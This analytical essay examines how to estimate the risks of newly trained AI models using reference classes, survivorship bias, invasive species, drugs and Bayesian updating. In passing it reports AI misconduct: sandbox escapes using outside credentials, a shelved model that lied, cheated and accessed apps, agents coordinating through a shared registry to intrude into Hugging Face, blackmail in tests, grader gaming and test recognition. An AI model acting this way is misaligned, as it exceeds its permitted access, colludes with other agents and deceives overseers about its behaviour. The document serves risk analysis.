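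Unwanted traits can be hard to remove from a training recipe. Developers often use an older "teacher" model to write the example answers for a new one. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test, and traces both largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the traits, but dropping the prompts did not. A developer who deletes the obviously bad examples may therefore still pass the traits on to the new model.

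OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra makes that release more reassuring only if OpenAI fixed what had gone wrong and the later model didn't just pass the tests by luck.

### From one version to the next

Recent releases suggest that earlier versions' records are a poor guide to how a new model will behave, because good traits don't seem to pass between versions as reliably as some bad ones do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment they were supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

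Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 (Schenck, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out — kind of*, 2026) and Mythos 5.2 exactly five months later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Predicting the newer model's behavior from the older one's record would have overestimated the rate by a factor of about 13. Part of the drop could be because the newer model is better at recognizing tests, but a real improvement of this size is also quite possible, since developers can train directly against a fault once they have found it.

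A record can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected its successor to be a major improvement. OpenAI shelved that successor before the end of the month. GPT-6 Astra had been good enough to release, but that did not guarantee the next version would be.

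Two training runs with the same starting point can produce different models. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes training a small model 60 times, in two groups of 30 runs. Within each group, the runs differed only by chance, yet all 60 models ended up somewhat different. One sounded like a Communist Party loyalist, some claimed to have feelings, and another mostly produced hyphenated nonsense. This was a toy project in which the model chose its own rewards, so little kept the runs from diverging. Ordinary training uses a fixed grader, which presumably makes the results more alike.

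A developer can change a model's behavior a great deal in five months, for better or worse, while evolution cannot change the human heart much in that time. This lets developers correct faults quickly, but it also means that old evidence about a model soon goes out of date.

### A billion users and many copies

More than a billion people now use AI. If each had one conversation a day, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would occur about 1,000 times a day. For failures that are quick and easy to notice, a few weeks of public use can reveal more than centuries of use revealed about many older systems.

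But these users are spread over many models, and everyone using a given model depends on copies of the same weights. If a fault appears only in circumstances that haven't yet arisen, none of the copies will have revealed it, and they may all fail together when those circumstances arise. The formula for copied constitutions also applies here. If the failures of any two copies have a correlation of 0.001, a billion copies provide no more information about the failure rate than roughly 1,000 independent systems.

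*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of shared risk. In the model, copies of an agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, there is an 80% chance that the environment rewards the task and a 20% chance that it rewards good conduct, and the rewarded choice is the same for every copy. Copies that make the other choice leave no successors.

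A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of being right, but if every copy does so, the whole line disappears the first time conduct matters. There is a 20% chance of this in each generation, so the line's chance of lasting 20 generations is 0.8^20, or about 1%. A line that has lasted ten generations has a perfect record but still has a 20% chance of disappearing in the next one. In a test environment that rewards only task completion, the same line would never fail. Brennan and colleagues show that a line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct, although each copy is then right only 68% of the time.

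Copies of an AI model don't all act alike. Brennan and colleagues describe an incident during a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents were working on cybersecurity tasks in separate environments. The agents discovered that they could all reach the same internal software registry and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Investigators also found that some agents refused or held back. The copies' behavior therefore wasn't perfectly correlated, but it would be a mistake to count the intrusion as 700 independent failures, or an earlier day without incident as 1,200 independent successes.

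When developers replace AI models quickly, users have less chance to discover slow harms. Harms from drugs have often come to light only years after approval, but a developer may replace a model after five months. If heavy use of chatbots slowly weakened people's skill at writing or diagnosis, users might not notice until several versions later, and nobody could easily tell which version had caused it. Developers also retire models because newer ones are cheaper or more capable, so a model's retirement isn't evidence that it was harmful, and one that stays on the market for a long time may do so only because of its price.

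### Whether good behavior carries over

A filter is much more useful if the behavior it selects for continues in new situations. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The model gave advice in training but had to act in the test, so it must have learned something more general than the training examples. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

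Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. A model's good score therefore means less if its developer trained it on similar questions, just as a student who has practiced last year's exam may do well on a similar one without knowing the subject.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was more pessimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over much better than others, because Lindsey was describing what often happens in practice.

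A test supports conclusions about new situations only if the developer's training methods have a record of carrying over to situations nobody trained for. The audits in Kutasov and colleagues' work are a sensible way to build that record, since the developers didn't train the model on them.

### Domestication and evolved drives

A model's lack of history is a disadvantage because it leaves people with less evidence, but it could also be an advantage if long histories produce dangerous traits. Human minds have a very long history, during which evolution may have rewarded their craving for power.

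The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI systems too. Biologists often say that it requires only three things: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expected it to produce selfish AIs that seek power and resist human control.

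Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* accepts that the three conditions may hold but rejects the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who does the selecting, because a breeder can favor the traits he wants, while blind natural selection favors whatever spreads. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is more like domestication, since people decide which models to build, copy and discard.

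If that is right, the survivorship objection is also partly reassuring, because a model that lacks the long history of a human mind may also lack the fear of death and hunger for status that evolution gave people. Its opacity would still be a problem, but people would have less reason to assume that it has hidden ambitions to compete with them.

Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for being lethal. Selection can also go wrong when people don't understand what they are changing. For most of history breeders knew nothing about genes, and new varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich grant that developers of opaque models are in a similar position.

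Dogs are a flattering example for the same reason that livers are. People have tried to domesticate many animals, and most attempts failed. Zebras remain hard to handle, although they are close relatives of the horse. The success of dog breeding doesn't show whether a new model will turn out more like a dog or more like a zebra.

A clever system could also notice what its developers select for and hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes its own conclusion. This counters Hendrycks's claim that selection gradually creates selfishness. But the o3 experiments suggest a simpler route to misleading behavior. A model can learn to say whatever earns points from its grader, even if it has no wish to survive.

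AI models could develop something like self-preservation even without natural selection. A system with almost any goal can pursue it better if nobody switches it off, an argument that Boudry and Friederich mention but leave aside. Models also learn from text written by people, who did evolve, and may imitate them. Brennan and colleagues cite artificial tests in which models that had not undergone natural selection resorted to blackmail when somebody threatened their goals or continued operation.

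Boudry and Friederich also respond to the worry that competition will force developers to cut corners. They point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because crashes ruined reputations. That comparison is encouraging where failures are visible and customers want safety, but less so where customers like the fault, as some people presumably liked a chatbot that flattered them.

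Boudry and Friederich's case depends on people keeping control of which models get copied. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computers and money, the result could be very dangerous. Selection would then favor systems that are good at spreading, as it has with malaria parasites, and the longer a system survived that selection, the more worried people should be.

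## Which reference class suits a newly trained model

People have compared AI models to livers, doctors, dogs, drugs and aircraft software. Each comparison puts a new model in a different reference class, and the choice can change the estimated risk by a factor of a thousand. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how to choose the right class.

### The consumptive Englishman

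The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics could be correct, yet for John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, the first implies that moving there will probably make him worse and the second that it will probably make him better.

The obvious remedy is to look at Englishmen with consumption. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, made this a rule in his 1949 book on probability, recommending the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but has fewer members. If 100 of 500 consumptive Englishmen had got worse in Madeira, a 95% confidence interval for the risk would be about 17% to 24%. If one of only five had got worse, it would be about 0.5% to 72%.

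Reichenbach's rule still requires judgment about how many cases are enough and which details matter. For example, the class of consumptive Englishmen can be narrowed to those over fifty or to those who travel in winter, and the two groups may have very different outcomes.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that all the main theories of probability have a version of this problem. Many philosophers had thought it affected only frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in a class. If probabilities are instead degrees of belief, for example, and people can start from any consistent set of beliefs, nothing in the theory makes 10% a better answer than 90% for John Smith. If the theory adds that beliefs should match known frequencies, people have to choose a class again. Hájek thought that theories could avoid the problem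 only by failing to explain why anybody should act on a probability.

Hájek thought part of the problem disappears if every probability is conditional. Smith's chance of benefiting can be 10% given that he is English and 90% given that he has consumption, without contradiction. P(benign | opaque) and P(benign | opaque and new) can likewise differ without either being wrong. But Smith still has to decide which number to act on, and Hájek conceded that this part of the problem remains.

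### Six candidates

A newly trained model resembles the members of at least six classes.

| Class | What they share with a new model | What filtered them | Base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodies, old ecosystems and old institutions | Nobody can follow all their steps | Long selection, and sometimes repair | Often low for survivors, mostly unknown for newcomers |
| Human minds | They answer questions and give reasons | Evolution, upbringing, exams and courts | No single rate |
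| Introduced species | They are new to their surroundings and can spread | Long selection in a different place | 1% to 25% spread, depending on the estimate |
| New institutions | People made them recently | Competition and politics | Constitutions last 17 years on average |
| New drugs | Developers test them before release, often without knowing how they work | Laboratory work and trials | 32% have a later safety event, and about 1% leave the market |
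| Earlier models | Developers made them by similar methods | Training and tests | Varies greatly between versions |

These base rates measure different things. The end of a constitution may harm nobody, and a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. Anyone comparing the classes has to decide first what counts as a failure. Even within a single class, the failure rate can vary widely, as it does for drugs.

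Earlier models are the narrowest class, and Reichenbach's rule would favor them if their statistics were reliable. But those statistics can change sharply from one version to the next, and developers often replace a model before anyone has watched it for long. People who want a steadier estimate have to use a broader class.

### Introduced species

An introduced species is a useful comparison because its long record at home may not apply in its new environment. European rabbits had long lived in Spain without overrunning it, but after settlers released them in Australia in the nineteenth century, they spread over much of the continent. Similarly, a model that has done well in tests is entering surroundings where nobody has tried it. The comparison is weaker for spreading, since rabbits breed by themselves and people still make most copies of AI models.

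Ecologists have also counted how often introduced species become invasive. The best-known estimate is the "tens rule" of Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter, who proposed in 1996 that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become invasive, or about 1% overall. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, studied the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent and found a success rate of about 50% at each step. That makes about 25% overall, 25 times the tens rule's figure.

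Survivorship bias may explain part of the difference. If a few birds escape and die out within a year, probably nobody records it. *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012) found that these missing failures make introduced birds look more successful than they are. Suppose the records show 50 successes in 100 introductions. If another 400 introductions failed unrecorded, the true success rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%.

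Time can bias the count in the other direction, since a recent arrival may look harmless only because it hasn't had time to spread. According to *Quantifying levels of biological invasion*, 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species were invasive, which is close to the tens rule's 10%. But researchers expected another 5,907 to become weeds, which would bring the total to 33%.

The rate also depends on the place. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), from the American climate research center NE CASC, describes a study of more than 12,000 plant species by Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley. They found that 17 to 25% of established species become invasive on average, with rates as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some mainlands. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that Jeschke and a colleague had separately proposed 25%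 for plants and invertebrates.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from even the lowest figure. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that some researchers cite the tens rule to play down the danger of exotic species, while others warn against doing so and call for precaution. Both groups can accept that 1% of introductions lead to invasions and still disagree about whether that is a small number. If 1,000 species arrive, it means ten invasions. People can't work out from a base rate how much harm each invasion would do or how much they should spend to prevent it.

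### Systems that resist control

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared neural networks with nearly the same systems that the reassuring argument relies on, but drew the opposite lesson. He classed neural networks with ecosystems, firms and brains as complex adaptive systems, which have many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and each other. He argued that people who try to control such systems in simple ways often get results they didn't want. For example, a city may build highways to relieve congestion but attract so many drivers that traffic gets worse, and a predator brought into a park to eat an invasive species may also eat native ones.

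Steinhardt and the people who find ecosystems reassuring can both be right about ecosystems. A town that leaves an old wetland alone benefits from its long history, but an engineer who redesigns the wetland may discover how little anybody understood it. AI developers are more like the engineer, because they keep changing their models.

Steinhardt himself raised the objection that firms consist of people with their own aims, whereas an artificial neuron has none. He replied that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, and that a model's users certainly adapt to it.

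A reader also objected that the argument was partly circular, since people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand. The reader added that most of the examples described a single attempt at control, although people can learn from a failed attempt and try again. Steinhardt had also used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to produce many of the examples, which the reader took as evidence that such systems are fairly easy to control.

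One answer to the charge of circularity is that complex systems can be defined without reference to bad behavior. James Ladyman and Karoline Wiesner define them by features such as many interacting parts, feedback and the lack of central control. A neural network in training arguably has these features, and so does a beehive. Beehives keep their temperature steady, so belonging to the class doesn't show that a system will behave badly.

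The point about repeated attempts is stronger. Steinhardt chose examples of failure, but he could also have chosen successes, such as the vaccination campaign that wiped out smallpox. Developers have also fixed faults from one version of a model in the next. Repeated attempts work only if people notice the failures and can recover from them, which is much more likely with a traffic jam than with a disaster that happens once.

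Steinhardt also adapted a maxim from John Gall, an American pediatrician who wrote a half-humorous 1975 book about why systems fail. Gall held that complex systems that work have always grown from simpler systems that worked. Steinhardt's version is that a large safe system often grows from a small safe one. He concluded that developers should keep a model safe throughout training and not count on correcting it at the end.

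That may be good advice, but the maxim is open to survivorship bias because it starts from complex systems that work. Suppose 1,000 complex systems grew from simpler ones, people designed ten from scratch, and 5% of each kind work. About 99% of the working systems will have grown from simpler ones, even though growing that way didn't make a system more likely to work. Gall also claimed that complex systems designed from scratch never work, which would supply the missing comparison, but he relied on anecdotes and didn't count cases.

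### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), shows how much an estimate depends on the reference class. He collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, will cause human extinction by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He called them priors, meaning starting points that people should adjust as they consider other evidence.

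One class was the arrival of a much more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and many large animals died out. Another was recognized threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases. Freitas-Groff's weighted average over fifty years was 6.69% for the first class and 0.00539% for the second, a ratio of more than 1,200 to 1.

Freitas-Groff listed the obvious weaknesses of both classes. Human hunters may have killed off other species by means that have little to do with AI. An asteroid has no goals, so it may be less dangerous than a system that does. A reader discussing his work suggested a narrower class, the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. He thought our species might have caused the extinction of one of about 18, or 6%, but considered the evidence too unclear to include.

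A third class was earlier inventions that had seemed threatening. None has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on what people assume beforehand. He used a standard formula that gives

0.5 / (n + 1)

after n inventions without an extinction. His lowest result, 0.61%, is what the formula gives for 81 inventions. He also made an estimate that counted whole categories of inventions instead of single ones. His highest result, 6.33%, is close to what the formula gives for seven categories. Another common formula, 1/(n + 2), gives 1.2% for 81 inventions and 11% for seven categories. People can therefore change the answer by a factor of 18 without disagreeing about a single historical fact.

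The choice of average matters too. Suppose one class gives 6% and another gives 0.005%. With equal weights, the ordinary average is about 3%, while the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers' product, is about 0.17%. If the lower class gets 90% of the weight, the ordinary average falls to 0.6% and the weighted geometric mean to 0.01%. Two people using the same two classes can therefore reach estimates as far apart as 3% and 0.01%, a factor of 300.

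An ordinary weighted average is right if each weight is the probability that a class gives the correct rate, because that is how probabilities of separate possibilities combine. Some forecasters prefer geometric means for pooling people's opinions, but a geometric mean of the classes' rates would be zero if any one rate were zero. Freitas-Groff avoided this by replacing zeros with the next-lowest figure.

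He described his work as rough, and some of the figures can't be right. His geometric mean for the chance that a current AI system would kill everyone is 0.139%, but the highest figure he averaged is 0.104%, and an average can't exceed its highest input. He also wrote in 2023, before several generations of much more capable models, and about a kind of AI that did not exist. His range shows how sensitive such estimates are, but it is not a forecast of what a model released this month will do.

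Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers with a class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff accepted that this happens but still found the exercise informative, because it shows which classes a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. On his figures, people who expect extinction mostly need to give a lot of weight to what humans did to other species, so they and their critics can argue about that weight specifically.

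### Matching on filter history

The survivorship objection suggests one way to choose a reference class, which is to compare a new model with things that have been through a similar filter. A filter can lower the failure rate of whatever passes it, as in the earlier worked example, but we can infer little about how often something fails from its opacity alone.

Insects released to eat weeds are introduced species that have usually passed a test before release, in which researchers offer them other plants to see whether they eat those too. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, looked for harm from 512 species, mostly insects, released against weeds. Only four (0.8%) were known to have reduced populations of other plants.

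That seems far better than the 25% that Jeschke and Strayer's figures imply for introduced vertebrates, but almost the same as the tens rule's 1%, so the tests appear either very effective or nearly useless, depending on the comparison. Neither comparison is fair, because insects are not vertebrates, spreading isn't the same as doing harm, and people choose these insects because they seem to eat only a few kinds of plant. Some harm may also have gone unnoticed, though Suckling and Sforza thought researchers would probably have seen a falling plant population.

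The failures are more informative than the total. In 1969, people released a weevil in North America to control nuisance thistles on grazing land. Tests had shown that it was safe for crops, but it also attacked native thistles, which few people at the time thought worth protecting. The filter removed insects that ate crops but not those that ate native thistles, so it failed the condition that a filter must remove the harms people care about. A moth that people released in the Caribbean to control cacti later spread to Florida, which the decision to release it did not cover, and it now threatens native cacti there.

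Suckling and Sforza judged that both outcomes were predictable, and that regulators would not allow either release today. Passing tests before release is therefore too broad a basis for comparison. The comparison should also consider what the testers looked for and where people later used what had been tested.

Each of these requirements leaves fewer cases. Only a handful of AI models may have passed similar tests and had similar abilities and uses, and those from the same developer may share the same faults. Matching on filter history can also distract people from other causes of harm. A model that can break into computer networks could do more damage than one that can't, even if both passed the same tests.

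A compromise is to start from a broad class and let the narrow one pull the estimate away from it. If k of n cases in the narrow class did serious harm, and the broad class has a rate of r, the estimate is

(k + mr) / (n + m),

where m is the number of narrow cases that the broad class is worth. Suppose one of five closely matched models did serious harm, and the rate among tested products in general is 2%. On its own, the narrow class gives 20%. With m at 20 the estimate is 5.6%, and with m at 100 it is 2.9%. The choice of m is a judgment, but it is at least visible, and other people can try a different value.

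### The claim that AI is different

Someone who rejects every comparison may seem to be avoiding evidence. *But AI is Different*, an essay from 2026, makes this complaint about arguments that AI threatens human survival. When a critic points out that people have controlled other populations, or that no current system improves itself without limit, proponents reply that a future superintelligence will be different. The essay calls one form of this reply "reference-class escape", because it places the system outside any sample. It concludes that "the premise cannot lose", and that people with the same facts can therefore put the risk at 1% or 50%. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about a book that uses parables and analogies to argue that AI will lead to catastrophe.

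The essay also argues that historians have full archives and still can't agree on what ended slavery, so people should trust armchair predictions about an unprecedented system even less.

A commenter called Luci, who claimed to be an autonomous AI agent, replied that if people know too little to say that AI is unlike past cases, they also know too little to say that it is like them. Luci thought people should therefore be very uncertain, and that this uncertainty favors caution when one mistake would be much worse than the other. Another commenter agreed that history is a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but saw no good alternative to reasoning from concepts for questions such as whether people will lose control of AI.

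Luci is right about the symmetry. The complaint is still fair against anyone who calls AI different whenever a comparison is inconvenient and never says what to expect from the difference. But people can reject a reference class in a way that others can test. For example, someone could have argued in 2025 that Waymo's record on city streets was weak evidence about freeways, because freeways have faster traffic and different kinds of roadworks. Those differences suggest where new failures might appear, and a long, clean freeway record would have counted against the argument.

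The survivorship objection is of this kind because it rests on one specific difference, the lack of a long history of selection. Researchers could test whether that difference matters by following many new opaque systems from their first day, including the ones that fail quickly. If the new systems were as safe from the start as the old ones, the objection would lose most of its force.

### Combining the classes

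Freitas-Groff cites forecasting research that found the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it. Nobody has found a single reference class that suits a new model, so a sensible procedure uses several. The forecaster first defines the failure and the period or amount of use. He then chooses the classes, writes down a rate and a weight for each, and updates the weights as the model builds its own record. He should set the initial weights before he sees the result, since it is easy to find reasons to favor a class once he knows what estimate it gives.

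Suppose the failure is a serious error in one task, and three reference classes have rates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. An optimist gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, while a pessimist gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. Each time the model completes a task without a serious error, Bayes' rule shifts some weight towards the classes with lower rates. The estimated chance of a serious error in the next task changes as follows.

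| Tasks without a serious error | Optimist | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 160 |
| 300 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 680 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

After 30,000 tasks, it no longer matters who started out optimistic. If the model had made one serious error in the first 3,000 tasks, the optimist's estimate would have been about 1 in 1,300 instead of 1 in 25,000.

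Neither forecaster can estimate a rate below 1 in 100,000, because neither considered a class with a lower rate. They should include a wide enough range of classes at the start. For a disaster that might happen once in a billion tasks, no record of practical length will make their estimates agree. In that case their initial weights largely determine the answer, and they should show how much the answer changes with the weights.

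The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, that they resemble later use and that somebody would notice an error. A pass is weaker evidence when a faulty model could easily pass too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a model would do serious harm. If 90% of harmless models pass a test and only 10% of harmful ones do, a pass lowers the chance to 0.6%. If harmful models often recognize the test and 60% of them pass, a pass lowers the chance only to 3.4%.

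When the developer releases a new version, the forecasters must decide how much of the old record still applies. If they count each old task as a tenth of a new one, 30,000 tasks without a serious error count as only 3,000. The optimist's estimate then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 25,000, and the pessimist's rises to 1 in 7,000.
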